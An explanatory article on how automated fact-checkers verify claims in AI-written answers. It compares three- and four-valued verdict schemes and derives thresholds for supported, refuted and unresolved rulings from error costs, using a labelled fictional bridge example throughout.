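# Three-valued and graded verdicts in automated fact-checking of AI output

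## How AI answers are checked, and what a forced true-or-false ruling loses

Automated fact-checking uses software to compare statements with evidence and rule on whether they are right. Researchers first proposed it as an aid to journalists and content moderators, but much of the work now goes into checking text that AI systems write. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Gemini, can write a fluent page in which most statements are right and a few are wrong, with no sign of which are which. People cannot check so much text by hand, so developers use other language models to do it.

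The unit of checking is the claim, a single statement from an AI answer that someone could check on its own. A verifier is a system that gathers evidence on a claim and gives it a label, called the verdict. The verdict is "supported" if the evidence meets the standard for ruling the claim true, and "refuted" if it meets the standard for ruling the claim false. Many claims meet neither standard, and their verdict is "unresolved", though datasets tend to call it "not enough information" or "not enough evidence".

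### Splitting the answer

Most checkers of long answers use a method called decompose-then-verify. As *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes it, a language model splits each sentence into claims, a search component fetches snippets of evidence for each claim, and a verifier model uses the evidence to label the claim. A last step combines the labels into a judgement on the whole answer.

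An invented case makes this easier to follow. Someone asks a chatbot about Ellenby Bridge (the bridge, the town and the river are all fictional) and receives this:

> Ellenby Bridge is 212 metres long, the longest bridge across the River Sarn. Ada Morrell designed it with a wrought-iron frame and drew the first sketch on a train. Eleven workers died during construction. The bridge opened in 1894 and closed to motor traffic in 1978. It did a great deal for the area.

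That is six sentences and, on a reasonable count, ten claims. Other counts are possible because splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence about California and New York banning plastic bags. It can be split into one claim per state, or further into claims such as "California exists". They ran several extraction methods on the same 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. One produced 7,420 claims and another 27,717.

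The splitter also has to leave out statements that can't be checked. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, criticize earlier tools for extracting everything, including a comparison of a plant pigment to a superhero cape, and then lowering a model's score when they found no evidence for it. Their tool, VeriScore, keeps only claims that describe an event or a state, with the details of time and place that identify it. It skips advice, opinion and fiction.

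Each claim then has to make sense on its own. "She drew the first sketch on a train" is useless as a search query, so the splitter adds Morrell's name and the bridge's. Missing context can cause a failed search or, more seriously, a wrong verdict. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a podcast guest called John Smith defends government regulations in an episode about electric vehicles, and the splitter shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A verifier might find that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and rule the claim false, though the original sentence was accurate. To measure how often missing context changes the verdict, Metropolitansky and Larson checked each claim twice, once as extracted and once with as much context as possible added. With evidence from Google Search, the verdicts differed for between 11.5% and 13% of claims, depending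 on the extraction method.

The sentence "They will update the policy next year" is unclear unless the reader knows who "they" are and which policy is meant. Claimify, the extraction tool that Metropolitansky and Larson built, drops such a sentence if the surrounding text does not settle its meaning, even when other parts of the sentence are clear. This seems sensible for a tool that feeds a true-or-false verifier. It also means that the tool can remove a vague claim before any verdict, so a tally of verdicts will not include it.

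### Finding evidence, judging and reporting

Automated fact-checkers get their evidence from different sources. VeriScore uses the claim itself as a Google query and keeps the titles, snippets and links of up to ten results. The system in *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts with DBpedia, a public database of facts, and searches the web only when the database does not settle the claim. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write more than a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked the articles' claims against Wikipedia and 133 vetted websites. They searched only for the name of each article's subject, so that the article's wording could not bias the search towards evidence that agreed with it.

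The choice matters a great deal for unresolved claims, because that label depends on the search as much as on the claim, and looking elsewhere can resolve it. Kolli and colleagues took 150 claims that an older dataset had labelled "not enough information" but for which their own system kept finding evidence. In over 70% of cases, at least one of two human annotators judged that evidence sufficient. The sample included only claims for which evidence had turned up, so the figure does not apply to every claim with that label.

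At the judging step a language model reads the claim alongside the evidence. Ullrich and Drchal (2025), in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, describe a simple version that won a fact-checking competition that year. In a single pass, the model writes questions and answers about the claim from ten sources, rates on a five-point scale how far it agrees with each possible verdict, and the verdict with the highest rating wins. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) is stricter. Its model must also state, passage by passage, whether the evidence backs or opposes the claim and with what confidence. Ordinary program code then inspects the reply. If the verdict is "supported" or "refuted" and no passage points the same way with a confidence of at least 0.6, the code replaces the verdict with "not enough information". The third verdict thus doubles as a fallback for a verifier that cannot produce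 its grounds. (How often verifiers get verdicts wrong is a separate matter.)

Fact-checking systems differ most in what they show the user. The system in *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) gives one of the fuller outputs, a written justification that names the error, corrects it and links to the source. Other products show only a colour or a percentage.

### Three labels, then a fourth

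The usual set of labels comes from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 185,445 claims that people wrote by extracting and altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators marked each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. For the first two labels, they had to select sentences that alone would give a reader strong reason to believe the claim true or false. They used the third for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could settle because they were too general or too specific. Annotators judged a further 6.63% of the claims, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered", too vague or ambiguous to use, and the dataset excludes them.

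Real-world claims are messier than altered Wikipedia sentences. In *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) collected 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, and added a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". It covers claims on which credible sources disagree, and claims that are technically true but misleading, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run unopposed. In the test set, 6.3% of claims carry this label and 6.2% carry "not enough evidence". Refuted claims make up 62%, since journalists mostly pick claims that look wrong.

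Fact-checking guidelines can share a label but differ on when to apply it. Both FEVER's guidelines and those of Schlichtkrull and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian". FEVER's annotators had to label it NotEnoughInfo even if they had a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. Schlichtkrull and colleagues allow "refuted", reasoning that so much has been published about Shakira that a Canadian connection would have surfaced. The evidence is nearly the same in both cases, but the guidelines set different standards of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be before a verifier may rule.

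Verdicts on AI-written text are distributed very differently from journalists' verdicts. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims from language models' answers against search results, and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Saeed and Razniewski found a similar pattern in a newer model, gpt-5-mini. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the model's claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% open. A wider search would presumably settle some of the open claims. But in both studies unresolved claims outnumber refuted ones by at least fifteen to one, so the results depend far more on how unresolved claims are handled than on how refuted ones are.

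### The ten claims under two labels

This is how a careful verifier judges the Ellenby Bridge answer when all three verdicts are available. Both the bridge and the evidence are fictional.

| No. | Claim | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ellenby Bridge crosses the River Sarn. | Maps agree | Supported |
| 2 | Ada Morrell designed Ellenby Bridge. | Her signed drawings, in the county archive | Supported |
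| 3 | Ellenby Bridge has a wrought-iron frame. | An engineering survey confirms it | Supported |
| 4 | Ellenby Bridge opened in 1894. | A newspaper report of the opening | Supported |
| 5 | Ellenby Bridge is 212 metres long. | The survey gives the same length | Supported |
| 6 | Ellenby Bridge closed to motor traffic in 1978. | The council's closure order | Supported |
| 7 | Ellenby Bridge is the longest bridge on the River Sarn. | The survey lists a 340-metre bridge downstream | Refuted |
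| 8 | Ada Morrell drew the first sketch of Ellenby Bridge on a train. | No source mentions it either way | Unresolved (no evidence) |
| 9 | Eleven workers died during the construction of Ellenby Bridge. | The builder's records count four deaths, a newspaper of the time eleven | Unresolved (sources conflict) |
| 10 | Ellenby Bridge did a great deal for the area. | Nothing that could settle it: "a great deal" and "the area" have no definite meaning | Unresolved (too vague) |

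Under AVeriTeC's scheme, claim 9 would get the fourth label and claim 8 would get "not enough evidence". Claim 10 is harder to label because it is vague. Under AVeriTeC's guidelines, annotators replace a vague claim with the more specific version that the journalist investigated, but an AI answer has no journalist's article to supply that version.

A verifier that must answer "true" or "false" has no accurate option for claims 8, 9 and 10. Ruling claim 8 false would mean asserting, without a source, that Morrell did not draw the sketch on a train, while ruling it true would mean endorsing a story that the verifier could not trace. Either ruling on claim 9 would favor one record over the other and hide their disagreement, which is the most useful thing the search found. Claim 10 has no checkable content, so "true" would wrongly imply that it had been verified, and "false" would suggest that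 the bridge did little for the area.

Forcing a true-or-false ruling also makes the error count depend on how unresolved claims are treated. Four of the ten claims are wrong if the three unresolved ones count as false, but only one is if they count as true. For gpt-5-mini's encyclopedia articles, the same choice changes the error rate from about 32% to about 1% on the same evidence.

Many tools make the choice less stark by labeling claims "supported" or "unsupported" instead of true or false. Song and colleagues defined three verdicts for their human annotators, but merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported" for all later experiments because so few claims were contradicted. The merged label is accurate, but it would cover 144 claims in their sample, and the evidence contradicted only nine of them. Anyone who reads "unsupported" as "wrong" will misread the verdict on the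 other 135, for which the evidence was inconclusive. Eldifrawi and colleagues keep an "unverifiable" verdict, which includes AVeriTeC's conflicting-evidence class. When they test on another dataset, they count its "misleading" and "partially true" claims as false.

Another way to avoid the problem is to test only on claims that have an answer. Kolli and colleagues removed the "not enough information" claims from their main experiment and reported 93.1% accuracy. When they included all three labels, accuracy fell to 70.2%. They acknowledge that their system assumes evidence can always be found and has no proper way to signal when evidence is missing.

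### Three uses of a verdict

How much a forced true-or-false ruling matters depends on how the verdict is used. Readers use verdicts to decide what to believe, and developers use them to evaluate models. During training, a verdict becomes a reward, a number that the process is designed to increase. The same unresolved claim may need to be handled differently for each use.

The reason a claim is unresolved is often more useful to a reader than the label. Someone writing a history of Ellenby would want to know that two records give different accounts of the deaths, and what those accounts are. Products have not always separated contrary evidence from a lack of evidence. In May 2024 Google described a button that colour-coded statements in Gemini's answers after a web search. Orange meant either that the search had found content likely to differ from the statement or that it had found nothing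 relevant, so claims 7 and 8 could have been the same colour. By October 2026 Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* described links to sources but no colours.

Developers need a count they can compare across models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports the share of claims in which a grading model with web access identified a factual error, and the share of answers with at least one such claim. Unresolved claims presumably do not count as errors under this wording, so the Ellenby answer would score one error in ten claims. The factuality measure in *Only Say What You Know* (2026) divides supported claims by all claims, so every unresolved claim lowers the score, and the same answer would get six out of ten. Both measures are defensible, but a model that fills its answers with untraceable detail would score much better on OpenAI's.

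In training, the choice of verdicts affects what the model learns to write. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a reward of 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between an answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The Ellenby answer gets 0 because the survey contradicts claim 7 and the builder's records contradict claim 9. Without those two claims, it would get 1, even with the train story and the "great deal" still in it. A reward that counted only supported claims would instead encourage the model to leave out the train story, even if it happened to be true.

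## Sorting the reasons a claim stays unresolved

Claims 8, 9 and 10 of the Ellenby Bridge answer are all marked "unresolved", but each needs a different next step. More searching might turn up a letter about Ada Morrell's train journey. It would not reveal what "a great deal" means, and it might only add a third figure to the two death counts. If a checker returns only "unresolved", the user has to work out which situation applies.

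Six reasons cover most cases. A checker can separate them by asking these questions in order and stopping at the first "yes".

| Question | Reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Would two reasonable readings of the claim get different verdicts on the same evidence? | The claim is ambiguous | Ask what it means, or check each reading |
| Is there no kind of source that could settle the claim today? | The claim cannot be checked | Drop it from the tally and say why |
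| Did the search break down before the verifier could read the results? | The search failed | Search again, and until then report the claim as unchecked |
| Do the results leave every part of the claim untouched? | Nothing relevant was found | Search other sources, then ask whether the silence counts against the claim |
| Would the evidence on each side justify a ruling if the other side did not exist? | Credible sources conflict | Report both sides |
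| Do the results settle part of the claim and leave the rest open? | Relevant evidence falls short | Search for the missing part |

### Applying the questions

A checker looks for ambiguity first because it cannot judge evidence until it knows what the claim means. Claim 10 is too ambiguous to check, since "a great deal" could refer to jobs, trade or population, and "the area" could be the town or the whole county. The annotation guide of Schlichtkrull and colleagues has a similar case, "Towns, cities, and states throughout the U.S. are being hurt by Amazon", which becomes checkable once "hurt" means losing state tax revenue. For an AI answer, the checker can ask the chatbot to restate the claim. If the chatbot replies that Ellenby's population doubled within ten years of the opening, a census could show whether that is true. If the chatbot cannot be more definite, the sentence should be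 removed.

Opinions, predictions and private facts cannot be checked, even when they are stated clearly. Schlichtkrull and colleagues contrast the opinion "cannabis should be legalized" with the claim that legalization has helped reduce opioid deaths, which evidence could support or refute. Their annotators judge whether a prediction, such as a rise in the price of crude oil next year, is plausible, not whether it is true. A checker could instead note a date on which to look again. What Morrell privately thought of the finished bridge cannot be checked if she never told anyone, but the train story can be, since a diary, a letter or an interview could have recorded it.

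Failed searches are common enough to distort results. When Saeed and Razniewski looked for web evidence on encyclopedia articles written by language models, they had to discard paywalled pages, pages behind human-verification checks, and pages with fewer than 200 characters of text. Of 433 subjects that Wikipedia did not cover, 122 yielded no usable evidence. They left these subjects out of their results instead of counting every claim about them as unresolved. This separates failed searches from real gaps in the evidence, but it also limits their figures to the better-documented subjects. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* likewise records the 262 crashes and malformed replies in its 4,688 runs as failures, never as withheld rulings.

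A search can also run normally but miss an existing source. The verifier cannot distinguish this from a lack of evidence. *Peerify* (2026) tests verifiers on claims from peer review, and one part of the test has a known correct verdict for every claim. In 36% of the 150 errors on that part, the supporting passage existed but never reached the verifier. In another 55%, the verifier had the right passage but left the claim unresolved because the passage lacked a fine detail from the claim, such as an exact count.

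Insufficient evidence is easy to mistake for proof. *MiniVer-V* (Chen, Kong and Cai, 2026) describes a video of a real flood with a caption that names the wrong city and year. The footage is relevant and confirms that there was a flood, but it cannot show where or when. In the Ellenby case, a ticket showing that Morrell took a train in the right month would have the same weakness.

Verifiers that can recognize a complete lack of evidence may still fail when the evidence is on topic but insufficient. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained small verifier models on scientific claims. One model was trained with a fixed placeholder in place of the evidence in every "not enough information" example. It scored perfectly on new placeholder examples but recognized none of 54 claims with on-topic evidence that human annotators had confirmed was insufficient.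 Using unrelated passages instead of the placeholder raised the recognition rate to 22%, and using passages that nearly settled the claim raised it to 69%. The wrong verdicts were mostly "supported". A verifier can therefore score well overall on the "not enough information" label even if it has only learned to detect missing evidence.

Claim 9 is a conflict because either record of the deaths would justify a ruling on its own. Before reporting it as one, a checker should make sure that the records count the same thing. The builder may have listed only its own employees, while the newspaper also counted subcontractors. Both figures would then be right, and the claim would be ambiguous. *Beyond Answer Voting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that settles disputes between steps in a language model's reasoning. The verifier's instructions similarly state that claims about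 different quantities or time spans do not contradict each other merely because they differ.

Finally, the label can be wrong. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* examined 34 claims that its simplest system had labelled "not enough information" although the correct verdict was "supported" or "refuted". The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It chose "not enough information" itself for 15 of these, and the program's validation rules replaced its verdict with that label for the other 18. One rule requires a verdict of "conflicting evidence" whenever the model has marked passages both for and against the claim. If the model outputs "supported" anyway, the program substitutes "not enough information", so conflicting evidence is recorded as insufficient evidence.

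### When an empty search counts against a claim

The search on claim 8 worked and found nothing about a train. Fact-checking researchers disagree on whether that should count against the story.

Saeed and Razniewski's verifier may answer "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement that is incompatible with the claim. If a claim dates a school to 1920 and the evidence gives 1850, the verdict is "refuted". If the evidence mentions only that the school is in Paris and teaches art, the verdict is "insufficient". The prompt puts this rule in capitals and gives worked examples, but the model still sometimes answered "refuted" when the evidence did not address the claim. A program that looked for phrases such as "does not mention" in the model's explanations changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts to "insufficient". A human reviewer also agreed with "refuted" less often than with the other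 two verdicts. The reviewer accepted 82% of the "refuted" verdicts based on Wikipedia and 70% of those based on other websites, though the second figure comes from a sample of only ten.

*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its system, ProClaim, checks claims against the scientific literature. The "refute" verdict covers both direct contradiction and a thorough search that finds nothing to substantiate the claim. "Uncertain" is for evidence that addresses the claim but is ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting. Ai and colleagues reason that a scientific claim carries the burden of proof, so nobody should accept it until evidence establishes it. They say explicitly that "refute" means the claim has not met that burden and does not mean it is false, though many readers will take it that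 way.

The train story would be "refuted" under ProClaim's definition after a thorough enough search, but it would stay "insufficient" under Saeed and Razniewski's however long the search went on.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows when each policy is right. Let t be the probability that the search would find support if the claim were true. Let f be the probability that it would find apparent support if the claim were false, perhaps because a rumour had spread. The chance of finding nothing is then 1 − t for a true claim and 1 − f for a false one, and the rule gives:

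odds after an empty search = odds before × (1 − t) / (1 − f)

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. Let t be the probability that a search finds something if the claim is true, and f the probability that it does if the claim is false. An empty search lowers the odds whenever t is greater than f, but it lowers them a lot only when t is close to 1. Finding nothing therefore counts against a claim to the extent that a true claim would probably have left a trace.

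Suppose an AI answer states that a certain head of state died yesterday, and a search finds no report of the death. Assume that such statements from this model are right 80% of the time, which gives odds of 4 to 1. The death of a head of state makes news everywhere, so the chance of finding a report if the claim is true (t) might be 0.999. The chance of finding one if the claim is false (f) might be 0.01, to allow for hoaxes. Finding no report multiplies the odds by (1 − t) / (1 − f), which is 0.001 / 0.99, or about 0.001. The odds fall from 4 to 0.004, and the probability from 80% to 0.4%. "Refuted" is therefore a reasonable verdict, even though no source has stated that the leader is alive.

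Suppose the answer gives the birthplace of a minor nineteenth-century scholar. Few people would have recorded it, and fewer records would be online, so t might be 0.1. With the same f, the multiplier is 0.9 / 0.99, or about 0.91. The odds fall from 4 to 3.6 and the probability from 80% to 78%. The search barely changes the probability, so the claim should stay unresolved.

The formula also shows that the condition is hard to meet. If a verifier may rule a claim false only when its probability of being true is below 5%, a claim that starts at 80% requires t to be at least 0.987. A claim that starts at 50% still requires a t of about 0.95. For the train story, t is far too low, because designers seldom record where they made a first sketch. And f may be nearly as high as t, because people repeat charming anecdotes whether or not they are true.

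A trace turns up only if someone recorded the fact and the search finds the record. So t is the product of two probabilities, and a weak search makes it small even for a famous event. If the verifier's search index is a week old, it cannot contain yesterday's death. Both t and f are then zero, and an empty result is not evidence for or against the claim. The same holds for any failed search, so a checker has to rule out failure before it treats an empty result as evidence.

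Even collections built for fact-checking have large gaps. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* looked at 99 AVeriTeC claims for which human annotators had cited web pages as evidence. For 33 of them, the web documents supplied with the claim included none of the cited pages.

Saeed and Razniewski's ban suits their own setting, because their web search keeps at most three pages per subject, which makes t low for most details. But the ban also prevents a checker from refuting an invented event that every newspaper would have covered. ProClaim's definition can handle such an event, but the verdict then depends on what counts as a "thorough" search. Ai and colleagues tested a language model without such a search, on 406 claims about molecular biology. Its verdicts were correct 60.3% of the time when it saw one abstract chosen by experts, and 52.2% of the time when it saw five abstracts from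 a simple search. In both conditions it returned "refute" too often, because it treated missing support as refutation.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues take a middle course close to the Bayesian condition. Their annotators may choose "refuted" without contrary evidence if they first establish that evidence for the claim should be available. To check a claim that India's central bank had banned 2,000-rupee notes and introduced 1,000-rupee ones, the annotator first learned that the bank posts all currency changes on its website, then looked there. Another claim was that the Indian government had announced an internet shutdown to prevent panic over the coronavirus. No announcement was found, but the relevant body did not publish in English, so an English search could easily have missed one. The right label was therefore "not enough evidence". For a disputed quotation, annotators should show that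 other remarks by the same person are on record, preferably on the same topic.

A search that finds nothing can also favour a claim. Another example is the claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence. One would expect to find no earlier curfew if this were true. The guide still prescribes "not enough evidence", since an older curfew might not be recorded online.

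The case for reaching a verdict from what a source leaves out is clearest when the source is complete. Computer scientists call treating whatever is missing from a source as false the closed-world assumption, and treating it as unknown the open-world assumption. *When Verification Fails* (2026) writes both into prompts for language models, so that missing support is enough to reject a claim only under the closed-world assumption. Neither assumption is right for every source. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to know whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. If the phrase is missing from the official index of all papers, the answer is no. If it is missing from the top 20 search results, or from a complete index of the main track alone, the answer is unknown.

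A checker needs more than a source's title to justify calling the source complete. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) lists what the justification has to cover, including the scope of the records, how long the collection keeps them, and whether the index includes all of them.

Language models are poor at judging when a fact's absence from a source justifies answering "no". Min and colleagues tested three models on questions where the listed facts stayed the same and only the completeness of the source changed. When the source was incomplete, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" in 37% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 41% and Gemma-4-12B in 76%. Stating the rule in the prompt lowered these figures to 27%, 13% and 45%. Telling Qwen to default to "unknown" as well halved its wrong "no" answers, but it then withheld 31% of the answers that a complete source justified, up from 13%.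 All three models did worst when only the type of source indicated that a list was partial, giving the correct "unknown" in at most 28% of such cases. Search results are usually partial too, with nothing stating that they are, so it seems unwise to let a verifier judge whether its own search was thorough. A safer design would have the program accept a "no" based on a missing fact only for named sources whose completeness someone has checked.

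### Belnap's four values

A single third label puts claims 8 and 9 together, although one has no evidence and the other has too much. The philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed a logic in the 1970s that keeps them apart. As *Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science* (2025) explains, Belnap wanted computers to be able to reason from information that might be missing or contradictory. (Indian logicians had distinguished the same four alternatives by the sixth century.)

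A claim's value depends on whether there is adequate evidence for it and, separately, whether there is adequate evidence against it. The claim is "true" if there is adequate evidence only for it, "false" if there is adequate evidence only against it, "both" if there is adequate evidence on each side, and "neither" if there is adequate evidence on neither side. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) asks a language model in one prompt whether it can verify a statement and in another whether it can refute it.

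Belnap ranked the values in two ways, which *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) sets out formally. The truth order runs from "false" at the bottom to "true" at the top, with "neither" and "both" in between and unranked relative to each other. The knowledge order runs from "neither" at the bottom to "both" at the top, with "true" and "false" in between.

The knowledge order explains why the two claims need different treatment. New evidence can only move a claim upwards. A letter from Morrell about the train would take claim 8 from "neither" to "true". Claim 9 is already at the top, and a third record of the deaths would leave it there. To bring it down, someone has to find a reason to discount one of the records, such as proof that the newspaper reported a rumour. (Belnap's values also come with rules for combining them, as do the three values of the logician Stephen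 Kleene, which matter once a checker combines verdicts on several claims.)

Four values cannot distinguish all six reasons, since "neither" covers an empty search, a failed search and insufficient evidence. Claim 10 fits none of the four values, because nobody can say what would count as evidence for it until someone specifies what it means.

### One label or several

The main argument for splitting the third label is that what people can do next depends on why a claim is unresolved. Someone who learns that a claim lacks evidence can keep looking, while someone who learns that sources conflict can read and weigh them. Readers also interpret "lack of evidence" and "divided evidence" differently, and a merged label doesn't show which one applies. Replacing the label with a single consistency score does not help. *Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026) points out that such a score hides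 the difference between conflict and ignorance. A score of 50% could come from two strong sources that disagree or from no sources at all.

The main argument for one plain label is that verifiers are bad at applying finer ones. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested several models on AVeriTeC's fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". All scored below 0.18 on F1, a 0-to-1 measure that combines the share of relevant claims a model finds with how often it is correct when it applies the label. But the study partly attributes the low scores to the label, which covers both contradictory evidence and selective use of evidence, so annotators have to make two different decisions at once. The scores are therefore a better argument against this label than against finer labels in general.

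Merging the labels might not help much either, since systems also do badly on plain "not enough evidence". *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* notes that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on that class or on the conflicting one. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) reports scores close to zero on both classes in a competition on claims that combine images and text.

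A compromise is to keep one label and record the reason in a separate field. Liu and colleagues do this with their verdict "unknown". The verifier must state whether the evidence was insufficient or the two claims were not comparable, and invalid output counts as a technical fault, not as a verdict. When checking AI answers, the verifier could choose from a fixed list of reasons, like the six above, so that developers could count them. Claim 9 would come back as "unresolved", with the reason "sources conflict" and both death counts attached. If the verifier chose the wrong reason, the verdict would still be right, and a reader could spot the mistake from the attached records.

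## Setting the standard of proof for each ruling

A verifier that rules a claim false only when the probability that it is true is below 5% will leave many claims unresolved. A limit of 20% will leave fewer unresolved but reject more true claims. The evidence can't show which limit is right, so whoever sets it must judge how bad each mistake would be, as courts have had to do for centuries.

### Three legal standards

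In most civil cases, the plaintiff wins by showing that their version of events is more likely than not to be true. American lawyers call this standard "preponderance of the evidence". American courts use a higher standard, "clear and convincing evidence", for some serious civil matters, such as allegations of fraud. Criminal courts use the highest standard and convict only if the evidence proves guilt "beyond reasonable doubt".

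In *Addington v. Texas*, Chief Justice Burger (1979) explained that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. They share it about equally in an ordinary civil case, while society takes on almost all of it in a criminal trial. Texas wanted to confine Frank Addington in a mental hospital indefinitely. The US Supreme Court held that a preponderance of the evidence was too low a standard, because wrongful confinement could harm Addington far more than releasing him could harm the state. But the Court also declined to require proof beyond reasonable doubt, because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never meet that standard, and people who needed treatment would go without it. The Court chose the middle standard, clear and convincing evidence, after weighing both the stakes and the kind of evidence psychiatry can provide.

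Judges don't normally put numbers on these standards, but some scholars do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes how they treat each standard as a minimum probability and derive it from the harm done by each kind of error. On this view, a court should convict if the odds of guilt are greater than the harm of convicting an innocent person divided by the harm of acquitting a guilty one. If a wrongful conviction is nine times as harmful as a wrongful acquittal, the odds must be above 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. The last column of this table applies the formula in reverse to give the harm of a wrong ruling against the defendant as a multiple of the harm of one in their favour.

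| Standard | Typical use | Probability required | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Contract and injury claims | Above 0.5 | 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Fraud, deportation, confinement in a hospital | About 0.75 to 0.8 | 3 to 4 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal charges | Above 0.95 | 19 |

### Why courts need only two outcomes

Ross (2024) points out in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that a court cannot end its work with a "maybe", because the accused must be either punished or released, and a child at risk must either leave the family home or stay there. When the evidence doesn't settle the question, courts rely on the burden of proof, a rule about which side has to prove its case. If that side falls short of the standard, it loses. In *In re B (Children)* (2008), a British case about taking children into care, Lord Hoffmann explained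 that the law has only the values 0 and 1. If the side with the burden fails to prove a fact, the court treats it as not having happened.

This works in court because a verdict decides what happens to the defendant. "Not guilty" covers both a defendant who is plainly innocent and one who is probably guilty, and both go free. (Scottish criminal courts long had a separate verdict of "not proven".) But readers rely on a fact-checker's verdict for information, so treating the unproven train story as false would misinform them.

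A fact-checker can still choose a default ruling. ProClaim places the burden of proof on the claim, while the reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* places it on the challenger by penalizing only contradictions. A fact-checker with no default needs two standards of proof, one for "supported" and one for "refuted", and returns "unresolved" when the evidence meets neither.

### Deriving the two limits from costs

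Let p be the probability that a claim is true, given the evidence. Ruling the claim supported does harm only if it is false. If that harm is a, the expected harm is (1 − p) × a. Ruling it refuted does harm only if it is true. If that harm is b, the expected harm is p × b. Withholding a ruling does harm w whether or not the claim is true, because the reader has to go without an answer or look further. The verifier should choose the option with the least expected harm.

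Passing costs no more than withholding when (1 − p) × a ≤ w. Rejecting costs no more than withholding when p × b ≤ w. Rearranging these gives the two limits:

pass when p ≥ 1 − w/a

reject when p ≤ w/b

The verifier withholds a verdict when p is between w/b and 1 − w/a. This range exists only if w/b is smaller than 1 − w/a, which simplifies to w < ab/(a + b). If w is larger than that, withholding never has the lowest expected loss. The verifier must then choose between two verdicts, as a court does, and should pass the claim when p is at least a/(a + b) and reject it otherwise.

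Suppose the penalty is 10 for passing a false claim, 5 for rejecting a true one and 1 for withholding. The verifier then passes claims whose probability of being true is at least 0.9 (1 − 1/10) and rejects those whose probability is at most 0.2 (1/5). At a probability of 0.95, passing has an expected penalty of 0.5, compared with 1 for withholding. One credible record supports claim 9 of the Ellenby Bridge answer, about the eleven deaths, and another contradicts it, so its probability might be about 0.5. The expected penalty would be 5 for passing it and 2.5 for rejecting it, so the verifier should withhold. The rule does not cover claim 10, which is too vague to have a probability.

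Only the ratios between the costs matter, so the units can be anything. Here is how the limits move with other stakes (the numbers are invented):

| What the claim is about | a | b | w | Pass from | Reject up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The history of a bridge | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| The safe dose of a medicine | 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| A flood warning | 5 | 100 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
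| A quiz answer | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The history of a bridge, for a book going to print today | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0.67 | Below 0.67 |

The medicine and the bridge have the same limit for rejection, because making it worse to pass a false claim raises the standard for "supported" but does not change the standard for "refuted". A court can't set the two standards separately, since its single threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. The last row has no middle band because 4 is more than ab/(a + b), which is 3.33.

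The cost of withholding is probably the hardest of the three to estimate. It is definite in the arrangement that Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Truthful AI* for judging AI statements. A cheap automatic check handles most statements, and those it is unsure about go on to a more thorough investigation. In that arrangement, w is the cost of the next investigation.

The loss from leaving a claim unresolved may also depend on whether the claim is true. If some readers believe unresolved claims anyway, the loss might be 4 for a false claim and still 1 for a true one. With a = 10 and b = 5 as before, the limit for passing falls from 0.9 to 0.86 and the limit for rejecting rises from 0.2 to 0.5. A verifier whose readers ignore the "unresolved" label should therefore reject claims far more readily.

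### Chow's rule and its weak point

This three-way rule is a version of one that engineers have used for decades in pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when a recognition system should decline to classify an input, and how the rate of refusals relates to the rate of errors. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the form for two classes. If every error costs 1 and a refusal costs c, the system answers "positive" when the probability is above 1 − c, "negative" when it is below c, and otherwise refuses. This is the rule above with a = b = 1 and w = c, so refusing makes sense only if c is below one half. (The same arithmetic can tell a model that answers questions when to say "I don't know".)

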